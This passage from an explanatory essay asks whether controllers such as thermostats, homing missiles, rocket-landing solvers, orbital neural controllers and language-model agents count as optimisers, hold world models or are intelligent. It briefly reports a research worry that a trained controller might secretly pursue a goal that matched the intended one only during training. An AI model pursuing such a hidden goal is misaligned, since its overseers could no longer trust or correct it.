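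He has since argued, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the definitions he attacked also leave out some real optimisers. For example, if a rocket has a backup computer that would have landed the stage equally well, the landing is no better than it would have been without the main computer, even though the main computer did all the steering.

The cap and the liver are good counterexamples to a definition that only compares the world with and without the system. They don't prove that a judge has to look inside, because the experiments with disturbances and changed effects exclude both. If someone unscrews the cap, it stays off. If Filan's employer started paying more to people in poor health, his liver would go on working as before. One commenter on his post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. It would stay on the bottle in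 far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, so an observer could tell the two apart without opening either.

Hubinger and colleagues do have a reason to expect search to matter, which is that it helps with unfamiliar situations. In their simplified model, a training process has a fixed amount of optimisation power, P bits, and has to prepare a system for N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend everything on tuning the system's responses, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can spend f bits on building a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up, and each situation then gets

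(P − f)/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, f is 400 and x is 20. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits and search gives 80, so tuning alone is better. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits and search gives 26. Hubinger and colleagues call some of the model's assumptions questionable, but it fits the examples. A thermostat faces very few situations and does well with a fixed rule, whereas almost every chess game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, which favors search.

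### A missile's formula

Many homing missiles follow a guidance law called proportional navigation. It relies on a fact that sailors use to avoid collisions. If another ship stays in the same direction while it gets closer, the two ships are going to hit each other. A missile wants the collision, so it steers to stop the direction of its target from changing. Its seeker measures how fast the line of sight, the straight line from the missile to the target, is turning. The missile then accelerates sideways at

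a = N × V × ω

where V is the closing speed, ω is the turn rate of the line of sight in radians per second and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose the target is 10 kilometres away, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line of sight is turning at 0.01 radians per second, a little over half a degree per second. Without steering, the missile would miss by about a kilometre. With N = 3, it accelerates at 3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. If the target flies straight, the turn rate falls as the missile corrects its course, and the commanded acceleration falls with it, to 15 metres per second squared halfway through the ten-second flight and zero at impact.

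Demski's guess is right for a missile like this one. The missile generates no candidate paths and has no scores to compare, so under the 2019 definition it belongs with the thermostat, not the chess program.

But the formula is the solution to an optimisation problem. A missile could also hit this target by accelerating at a steady 20 metres per second squared for ten seconds. Engineers can measure the effort each plan takes by squaring the acceleration and adding it up over the flight. The steady plan scores 20² × 10 = 4,000, while the plan that starts at 30 and falls evenly to zero scores 3,000. Control engineers showed in the 1960s that no plan can hit a straight-flying target with a lower score, as long as the course corrections are small.

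A missile with a faster computer could try thousands of plans in flight and follow the one with the lowest score. It would fly practically the same path as the missile with the formula, but under the 2019 definition only the one that searches is an optimiser.

### Solving for a landing path in flight

No such formula exists for the landing rocket. Blackmore notes that engineers have had a general solution for landing in one dimension, straight down, since the 1960s, but not in three. The rocket also has to stay within its thrust and fuel limits and avoid any path that goes through the ground. SpaceX therefore has the onboard computer solve an optimisation problem during the flight. The rocket crashes if the computer doesn't find a workable path in time, and it may run out of propellant and crash if the path isn't the best one.

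This is feasible because engineers can make the problem convex. In a convex problem, the average of any two permitted plans is also permitted, and it uses no more fuel, or whatever else is being minimized, than the two plans use on average. A search that keeps improving its plan therefore ends up at the best one, because it can't get stuck at a plan that is only better than similar plans. Rocket landing doesn't start out convex, because a running engine can't throttle down to zero. Thrusting left and thrusting equally hard to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero thrust, is not. Researchers loosened the thrust limit to make the problem convex, then proved that the best plan for the loosened problem also obeys the original limit.

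Dueri, Zhang and Açikmeşe, in *Automated Custom Code Generation for Embedded, Real-time Second Order Cone Programming* (2014), describe a solver of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

1. The solver starts from a guess that does not have to be a possible flight.
2. It solves a set of equations to find a direction in which to change the plan, then solves them again to correct for errors in the first approximation.
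3. It changes the plan in that direction, choosing a step short enough to keep the method stable.
4. It compares the plan's cost with a lower limit on the cost of any plan, which it calculates at the same time. If the gap is small enough it stops, and otherwise it goes back to step 2.

For example, if the plan would burn 400 kilograms of fuel and the lower limit is 399, no other plan can save more than 1 kilogram. The solver can also detect that no permitted path exists. The solver guided a NASA test rocket on three flights, and the rocket could fly more than 2.5 times as far sideways as before. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) lists the Mars landings of Curiosity and Perseverance, and SpaceX's rockets, among the uses of control based on convex optimisation. The methods are still improving. *Onboard decision-making record* (Sprague, 2024) reports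 that a University of Washington algorithm met NASA's requirement to compute landing guidance on board in less than a second.

Solving such a problem may not count as search. The solver never compares two rival plans, as a chess program does when choosing between giving up its queen and keeping it. It calculates each plan from the one before, and every starting guess leads to the same lowest cost. The computer is arguably just working out an answer, as a calculator does.

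But the solver produces a series of plans, scores them with an explicit cost function and uses only the last, which is how Demski describes selection. Hubinger and colleagues also count the learning algorithms that train neural networks as optimisers, because they search through settings of the network. Most of those algorithms improve one candidate step by step, as the rocket's solver does. Excluding the solver would mean excluding them too, so it is more consistent to call both search.

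The 2019 definition therefore groups the landing rocket with the chess program, and the homing missile with the thermostat. This division is clearer than any the outside tests gave. But even very simple programs belong in the rocket's group. A program that compares the prices of three plane tickets and picks the cheapest, for example, also searches through possible outputs for the best score.

### Training a network to imitate the solver

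Onboard solvers need a lot of computing power, and spacecraft computers are slow. For most missions, engineers still calculate the best path on the ground and upload it, and the spacecraft's controller corrects any deviation. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control*, point out that this can waste fuel, because once a spacecraft is off its planned path, a new path from its current position may be better than returning to the old one.

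Their alternative is to solve the problem in advance and train a neural network on the answers. Engineers run a solver on the ground for many starting states and record the best command for each state along the way. They adjust the network until it gives nearly the same commands. In flight, the network takes the measured state and produces a command in a single pass, using orders of magnitude less computation than a solver. Izzo and colleagues say the network and the solver would be equivalent if both computed the true best command without error.

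In practice the network makes errors. Most studies have trained such networks on tens of thousands of paths at most. If the spacecraft drifts into a state unlike any in the training data, the network's commands can make it unstable. The fastest path also often requires switching abruptly between full power in one direction and full power in the other, which is hard for the network to imitate.

Izzo and colleagues tested the idea on small drones, whose processors are about as powerful as some in orbit. One network had three layers of 120 artificial neurons and ran onboard 450 times a second. In early flights between two hovering points, turning forces the engineers had not modelled made the drone dive and overshoot its target. The engineers then trained a network with an extra input, the difference between the turning forces their model predicted and those the sensors measured. This made the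 flights much more stable.

The imitating network produces the same kind of command as the solver, but through a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Unless training happened to create a search inside it, it is not an optimiser under the 2019 definition. Yet most people would call the network AI and the solver engineering.

### Two learned controllers in orbit

Two teams flew trained controllers in space in 2025. Neither controller imitated a solver. Both teams used reinforcement learning in a simulator instead.

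*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller from the University of Würzburg that turns a satellite to point in a chosen direction. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. The controller is a neural network with three layers of 64 artificial neurons and about 11,000 adjustable numbers. Once a second it takes in 39 values, including the pointing error, the rate of turn and its own last command, and gives a command for each wheel. It trained for more than a billion simulated steps, with the satellite's resistance to turning varied by up to 15 percent so that the network would not depend on exact figures.

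On 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds, then held it there for over four and a half minutes. After further training, it made seven turns in a row on 17 December, getting within 1 degree each time in 44 to 96 seconds. The same turns took 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. Differences like this arose partly because the real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the simulator had not included.

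The satellite already had a classical controller for this job. Like the simplified Proton controller described earlier, it counteracts both the pointing error and the rate of turn, and its behaviour depends on two main constants. In the same seven turns, it got within 1 degree only three times. Engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so the comparison was not fair, and Djebko and colleagues present the controller only as a reference.

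In orbit, the network was as fixed as the classical formula, though much longer. It was a file of about 105 kilobytes that did not change during a turn, and the satellite's software used it only to turn input numbers into commands. The University of Würzburg says the controller is special because its makers did not build it from traditional, fixed algorithms, which is true of how they made it but not of how it ran in flight.

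The US Naval Research Laboratory ran its test inside the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard controller of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves with fans, with a trained network. The network attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. It undocked, turned and moved as instructed, but its first attempt to redock failed. Other software detected that the position error was too large and switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered another attempt, which succeeded.

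A companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the network's performance depended on its training. The network that flew had trained on tasks that grew harder over 22 levels, and in simulation it reached its goal 92 percent of the time. A network trained on the full range of tasks from the start succeeded only 10 percent of the time. The network that flew was still less accurate than the standard controller, though it stayed within the robot's normal limits of 10 centimetres and 20 degrees. In simulation, it handled changes in the robot's mass only about as well as the standard controller, although the team had hoped that training would help with this.

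The Würzburg team claims the first AI-based attitude controller in orbit, and the naval team claims the first use of reinforcement learning on a free-flying robot in space. Stanford University (2025) says its researchers were the first to show that machine-learning-based control can work aboard the station. Classical controllers had been pointing satellites and flying Astrobee for years. In each case, the engineers' way of making the controller was new, and "AI" refers to that method when people apply the term to these machines.

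### When two controllers give the same commands

An onboard solver and a trained network that give the same commands in every test may give different ones later. This is the best argument for judging controllers by their structure, even though it seems odd that only one of the two could be AI when their commands match. If someone builds a tower near the landing pad, an engineer can add it to the solver's list of limits, and the next path will go around it. The network has no input for towers, so the engineer would have to train it again. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program learns to reach the doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested on a door of another color.

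Structure also affects what engineers can prove. With a solver, they can show that its plan is close to the best possible. Chapin and colleagues note that engineers can analyse classical control software mathematically before a flight, but that nobody can yet verify a learned controller to the same level. In both 2025 tests, conventional software stood by to take over or shut the network off. Filan has a different safety reason for looking inside. He worries that a trained controller might be running its own search to pursue a goal that resembled the intended one only during training.

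But these are all reasons to expect different behaviour in situations nobody has tried. They make structure useful evidence of how a system would behave, especially when testing would be expensive or dangerous. They don't show that structure matters for its own sake. If the solver and the network gave the same commands in every situation, including the one with the tower, it is hard to see what the solver would have that the network lacked.

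A common objection is that this would make a mere lookup table intelligent, when looking up an answer seems to take no intelligence. Dueri and colleagues mention a method in which engineers calculate solutions in advance, store them in a table and have the controller interpolate between entries. Such a table can replace a solver only when there are few situations to cover. A rocket's state includes three numbers for position, three for velocity and one for mass. With 100 possible values for each, the table needs 100⁷ entries, or 100 trillion, and letting the pad move in two directions multiplies this by another 10,000. A table for the whole of chess would not fit on any computer. A real machine that does well in a wide enough range of situations must therefore be working out its answers somehow, and an observer can know this without opening it.

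The 2019 definition is also both too broad and too narrow to match the ordinary meaning of "AI". It includes the program that compares ticket prices but, like Flint's definition of an optimising system, excludes most networks that recognise images. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to identify systems that might pursue a dangerous goal, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient even for that purpose.

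So if "AI" describes how engineers made a controller, the network is AI and the solver may not be, but if it describes what a controller can do, either both are AI or neither is. The table applies both ways of looking inside to the six systems.

| System | How it produces a command | Does it search while working? | Where its rule came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | It gives none | No | Gunners aimed it |
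| Thermostat | Compares the temperature with the setting | No | Engineers wrote it |
| Landing rocket | Solves for a path, then follows it | Yes, by improving a plan step by step | Engineers wrote the solver |
| Homing missile | Multiplies its measurements by a constant | No | Engineers derived the formula |
| Chess program | Compares many lines of play | Yes | Programmers wrote the search, and training tuned how it scores positions |
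| Language-model agent | A network produces text, which tools carry out | Often, by trying several solutions | Mostly training |

The language-model agent is the hardest to place. Its network does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of a word, much like the network on the satellite. But the agent can write down three ways to fix a bug, try each and keep the one that passes the tests, so it selects among options by testing them on real files. It is much harder to establish whether the network also searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers understood too little of what happens inside neural networks to check, and had no precise definition of an optimiser to check against.

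## Does good control require a model of the world?

The landing rocket's computer can work out a path in flight because it contains equations for how each burn would move the stage. Such equations are a world model, which is anything inside a system that can be used to predict the effects of the system's possible actions. A homing missile that follows a fixed formula seems to have no such model, yet several theorems appear to imply that it must, because anything that controls a system well has to contain a model of that system. If this is right, even a thermostat has one of the main ingredients of intelligence.

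A world model can be very rough. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for many kinds of predictor and simulator, and a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. This broad definition is sensible, but people may be tempted to prove that every controller has a model by counting almost anything as one.

### The good regulator theorem

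The best-known theorem comes from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R. Together, these determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action R in the same state S, so R = h(S) for some function h.

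Suppose that nights are cold or mild with equal probability, and that a regulator senses the weather and decides whether to heat a house.

| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | Comfortable | Stuffy |
| Heating off | Chilly | Comfortable |

One regulator heats a house on every cold night and, at random, on half of the mild ones. The house is comfortable three-quarters of the time and stuffy the rest, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator never heats on mild nights, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If a regulator chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common.

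Suppose the house also has an electric heater that works as well as the furnace. Choosing between them by coin toss on cold nights does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. Without the coin, the regulator has a fixed rule for each kind of night, and they call this rule a model of the weather.

They concluded from this that someone designing a regulator for airport traffic could start by building a model, without worrying that the work would be wasted. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment, to the extent that it is a successful and efficient regulator.

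These conclusions don't follow, because a rule for acting need not be a model of anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at the same angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so it qualifies as a model of that position under the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) adds that low entropy is not the same as success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would get an excellent score.

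In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth says the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper." He also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. A regulator that copied this input to its output could then count as a model.

The slogan is still influential. Alicea, Hough and colleagues use the theorem to propose that intelligence is "embodied non-purposeful good regulation" in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025). Their account relies on a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system. The 1970 proof doesn't establish such a match, because its function can assign the same action to every state of the system.

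The theorem also fits a thermostat less well than it seems to. The regulator in the example senses the weather, which causes the disturbance, while a real thermostat responds to errors in the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error primitive because it can't act until something has gone wrong. They contrast it with how a cow responds to a stream of icy air. Sensors in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. The cow's brain can also respond to a fall in blood temperature, but only as a reserve. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem covers both arrangements, but that an error-controlled regulator is a model in a weaker sense.

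### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth asked when a regulator would have to store something that deserves to be called a model, and his answer involves information that arrives at two different times.

Suppose a greenhouse controller reads the weather forecast in the evening and stores a note. At midnight it receives the price of heating and decides whether to heat. A frost would destroy plants worth $100, so heating pays if the chance of frost times $100 is more than the price. If the price is always $50, the note only has to record whether the chance is above 50 percent. If the price could be anything up to $100, the note has to record the chance itself. For example, at a price of $35, the controller should heat if the chance of frost is 40 percent but not if it is 30 percent. If memory is limited, the note should contain nothing else, so two forecasts that both imply a 30 percent chance should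 leave the same note.

Wentworth proves a general version of this. The note has to be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the early information, if four conditions hold:

- The regulator always makes the best possible decision.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until more arrives.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
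- The later information can set many different tasks, enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them.

This theorem is much better, but it applies to few real controllers, which are rarely optimal and often have more memory than they need. A simple thermostat, for example, has only one task and doesn't need to remember this morning's temperature. The stored note is also a belief about the current state of the world, and it need not include how the regulator's actions would change that state. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows the outcome to depend on chance as well as on the state and the action.

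### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a theorem in control engineering in 1976, known as the internal model principle. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states informally that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to follow and the disturbances it has to cancel.

Integral action in the earlier crosswind example is a simple case. If w is the wind of 1 metre per second, x the vehicle's distance from its path in metres and z the running total that the controller adds to its correction, then

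x′ = w − 0.1x − z

z′ = 0.0025x

The vehicle drifts 7.4 metres off its path in the first 20 seconds and then returns. By the end of its 300-second descent, it is within a millimetre of the path. The running total, z, ends up equal to the wind speed, although nothing on board measures the wind. From then on z stays constant without further correction, just as the wind does, and in this sense the controller reproduces the wind's dynamics.

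If the wind instead gets stronger by 0.01 metres per second every second, the same controller settles 4 metres off the path, because its running total can keep growing only while there is an error. To cancel this wind completely, the controller needs a second running total, so that the correction can keep growing after the error is gone. For a wind that swings back and forth in a regular rhythm, it needs a component that oscillates in the same rhythm.

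Wonham gives two versions of the principle. In one, a controller that is driven only by error and eliminates it completely must contain such a model. In the other, a controller that keeps eliminating the error even if the details of the system change slightly must both use error feedback and contain the model. The proofs also assume that the whole system is stable and that the controller's states reveal what the outside process is doing. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, largely grants that these assumptions already contain the conclusion, but defends the theorem on the grounds that they are supposed to hold for real controllers that are doing their job.

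The demand for perfect control matters most here. Without the running total, the vehicle has no model of the wind but still stays close to its path, so engineers who can accept a small error don't need a model.

The model is also very narrow, because it reproduces the pattern of the disturbance but not the effects of the controller's own actions. If someone reversed the steering, the running total would push the vehicle further and further off course. Wonham says that the principle, as he states it, represents only a primitive "intelligence", and he leaves learning and problem-solving for later work.

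Thobani thinks even this definition of a model is too broad. The spring in a bicycle's front suspension gets shorter when the ground under the wheel rises, so its length tracks the height of the ground. With suitable definitions of the parts and of success, the bicycle meets every condition of the theorem. But the spring's length reflects only the ground currently under the wheel, so nobody could use it to predict the next bump.

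Thobani argues against the obvious reply, which is to require that the controller keep following the outside process without being pushed by it. The counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as radioactive decay. Someone could work out the height of every later wave from the rock's resting place and its clock, and so could sort the rock's states into "high" and "low" and call it a model of the sea. Thobani says the rock lacks a real model, because a real model makes predictions that a system can use to guide what it does.

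The running total meets this standard better than the rock does. The controller uses the total as a stand-in for the wind, and correctly predicts that the wind will stay the same. We can probably call the total a model with a single number in it.

### A governor without a model

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a system can control something well without representing it. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed as its load changes. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and upward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

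*What else could it be?* (2010) summarizes van Gelder's argument, which contrasts this governor with a computational solution to the same problem. A computer would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate a change to the valve, make that change, and repeat. The governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and a pair of equations describes them both.

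The angle of the arms does depend on the speed. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle settles at 34 degrees from vertical if the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at 62 degrees if it turns 80 times. But the arms take time to move, so their angle doesn't always correspond to the current speed. Just after a sudden jump from 60 to 80 turns a minute, they are still near 34 degrees. Van Gelder thought that "representation" was too simple a concept to describe this relationship.

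William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that people who make this argument wrongly think their account avoids stand-ins for things outside the system. In his view, the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the linkage needs something to stand in for the speed when it sets the valve. The psychologist Tonneau traces the dispute to different conceptions of representation.

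Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms carries information and that the governor uses it. But the governor still has no world model, since nothing in it predicts what would happen if the valve opened further. Similarly, a thermometer reading represents a room's temperature but doesn't predict how a furnace would change it.

The governor is not a counterexample to the internal model principle, because it doesn't regulate speed perfectly. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. That happens only if the arms hang lower, which requires the engine to run a little slower than before.

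### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) takes another approach, in which an observer describes the governor as if it were making predictions. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues turn a similar idea into a theorem that covers every good regulator.

The setting is a system and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. The system acts according to its internal state. The environment then changes and sends back a sensor reading, which updates the system's state. An observer chooses which combinations of system state and environment state count as good. The system is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the two stay in good combinations forever.

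Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a furnace in a room that warms by 1°F per step when the furnace is on and cools by 1°F per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the furnace off when it reads 69°F and on when it reads 67°F. Starting at 67 with the furnace on, the room goes to 68, then 69, then back to 68 and 67, and the cycle repeats. The temperature is always 67 or 68 while the furnace is on and 68 or 69 while it is off.

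An observer can therefore say that a thermostat that is on "believes" the room is at 67 or 68. The thermostat's beliefs also change in a reasonable way. One step of heating takes the room from 67 or 68 to 68 or 69. If the sensor then reads 69, the thermostat switches off, which corresponds to believing the room is at 68 or 69. This belief is true but less precise than the reading. Virgo and colleagues allow this, since a reasoner may forget details it no longer needs.

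"A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" proves that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof needs none of Conant and Ashby's extra assumptions. The observer has to decide where the system ends, what its goal is and which set of safe combinations of system and environment states to use. The beliefs therefore depend partly on the observer's choices, as they do in Dennett's intentional stance.

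The theorem even applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as evidence rules out suspects. Because an interpretation can be this trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start with a model.

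The theorem covers both doorstops and detectives, so we can't use it to work out which controllers are intelligent. It does suggest that anyone judging a controller's intelligence should consider how much the beliefs attributed to it change with the evidence. The thermostat's beliefs switch between only two rough estimates. An observer could attribute far more detailed beliefs to the landing rocket, because it tracks its position, speed and remaining fuel. Virgo and colleagues leave an exact measure of this to later work.

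### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this view by proving that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment.

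The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, that the agent can see the current state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, then the estimate of P recovered from the agent's policy is off by at most

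√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The recovery works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up on the right 75 percent of the time when it heads right. It must return to the middle and head right 100 times, and it can aim to end up on the right either at most r times or more than r times. If r is 20, a good agent chooses more than 20, and if r is 95, it chooses at most 95. It should switch when r is about 75, so we can infer the 75 percent from its choices without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability.

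With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 65 percentage points for n = 2, 6.5 points for n = 101, and 0.65 points for n = 10,001. The model recovered at n = 2 is therefore almost useless. At n = 101, the maximum error rises only to 8.7 points if the agent has half the best possible chance of success.

Good control does not imply a world model when an agent has a single short-horizon goal. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's policy need not contain any information about how likely each action is to work if the agent cares only about the next step. A mouse that wants only to be on the right after its next move should head right whether that works 51 percent of the time or 99 percent, so it just needs to know which action is better. Similarly, a thermostat can do its job by switching the furnace on whenever the room is cold.

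Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of their environment. It also shows that, for the theorem to hold, an agent only needs to be competent at goals that combine two alternatives.

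This is the strongest of the theorems because it requires a model that predicts what actions do. But it shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table that covered every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters more for explaining how the agent thinks than for predicting what it could do.

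Adapting to a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. An agent can be competent at many goals without all of this knowledge. Testing a machine after rewiring its controls can therefore reveal gaps in its knowledge that testing it on new goals would not.

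### World models in the six systems

The table compares what each system contains with what its task requires. As before, the missile is one with a fixed formula.

| System | World model inside it | Does its task require one? |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | None | No, since it takes no actions |
| Thermostat | None | No, a fixed rule is enough |
| Landing rocket | Equations for its own motion | No theorem here says so, but it has to plan burns ahead |
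| Homing missile | None | No, it can keep correcting its course |
| Chess program | The rules of chess | In practice yes, since it plays by looking ahead |
| Language-model agent | Probably one spread through its network | Yes, if it is competent at enough long tasks |

The missile's engineers did need a model, the equations of motion, to derive its formula, but the missile could then fly without those equations. Similarly, training can produce a controller for a single job without leaving a general model inside it.

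The rocket's equations are a world model, and a more explicit one than anyone has found in a language model, but they cover only the flight of one vehicle. The theorem about general agents shows that an agent must have a model if it can achieve many different goals, and the rocket has only one kind of goal.

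## Testing the system on other tasks

People who deny that the landing rocket is intelligent usually say that it steers well, but only at this one task. It can't play chess or book a flight, and it couldn't even land a different kind of rocket unless engineers rewrote its equations.

Yudkowsky would partly agree. In 2008 he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation is the steering itself, which he measured in bits. The definition also requires it to be efficient and cross-domain, and the rocket may not meet those conditions.

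"Cross-domain" means that the system can steer in many areas. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches them can build a dam, and might give it a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky doesn't require success at everything. Mathematicians have proved that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, and he thought that even humans were better at throwing spears than at writing programs.

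He included "efficient" because of evolution, which also works across domains. It produced both the bee and the beaver, but only by running millions of real trials, and he puts its intelligence at zero. He suggests dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses. Alternatively, one could ask how much prior design work it would take to get the same result from the same resources or fewer.

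Neither kind of efficiency counts against simple machines. In the earlier scores against a wide baseline, the thermostat got 5 bits for keeping a room within a degree, and the chess program got 196 for winning a game. The thermostat needs only one comparison to control the furnace. If the chess program examines a billion positions during its game, it scores about 0.0000002 bits per position. The alternative measure favours the rocket because researchers worked for decades on computing landing paths, but it credits the machine with their thinking. One reader also objected that people don't use the word "intelligent" this way. If a supercomputer thinks like a third-grader, and a phone with a thousandth of the resources thinks like a second-grader, most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. Excluding the rocket therefore depends mostly on breadth.

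### Tall and flat predictors

Another reader that year ranked machines by the range of things they can predict. By this measure, a machine that can only predict where a fly ball will land is not very intelligent. It is slightly more intelligent if it can also predict where a mortar shell will land, and more so if it can predict how to land a rocket on the moon. It would be more intelligent still if it could also predict the odds that a cannonball will hit a fort's walls.

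The reader pictured each predictor as a shape on a graph, with problems along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A "tall" predictor is very accurate on one problem, while a "flat" one does slightly better than a coin toss on many. The reader proposed comparing how much area each covers with the same resources, and ignoring any predictor that isn't very wide. Suppose a landing computer beats a coin toss by 49 percentage points on one yes-or-no problem, and another system beats a coin toss by 2 points on each of 30 problems. The areas are 49 and 60, so the flat predictor ranks higher.

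This depends on how one counts problems. If landing at each of fifty sites counts as a separate problem, the landing computer's area rises to 2,450. A fair comparison needs a principled way to weight each problem.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to do this. After reviewing many definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

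Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and the symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
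- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is its average performance with each environment weighted by 2^(−K(μ)).

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin comes up heads 90 percent of the time, always guessing one wins 18 percent of the time, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two wins 81 percent. Legg and Hutter point out that the same framework describes a controller and the thing it controls if one renames the parts, so the formula applies to a thermostat as much as to a chess program.

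Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is needed because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well, but gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should do better on average, and the weights ensure that it does.

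Deep Blue scores very low. It earns almost the full reward in chess, but chess is fairly complex, so it has a small weight, and the program does nothing useful anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The landing rocket would also do badly, because it can do only one task.

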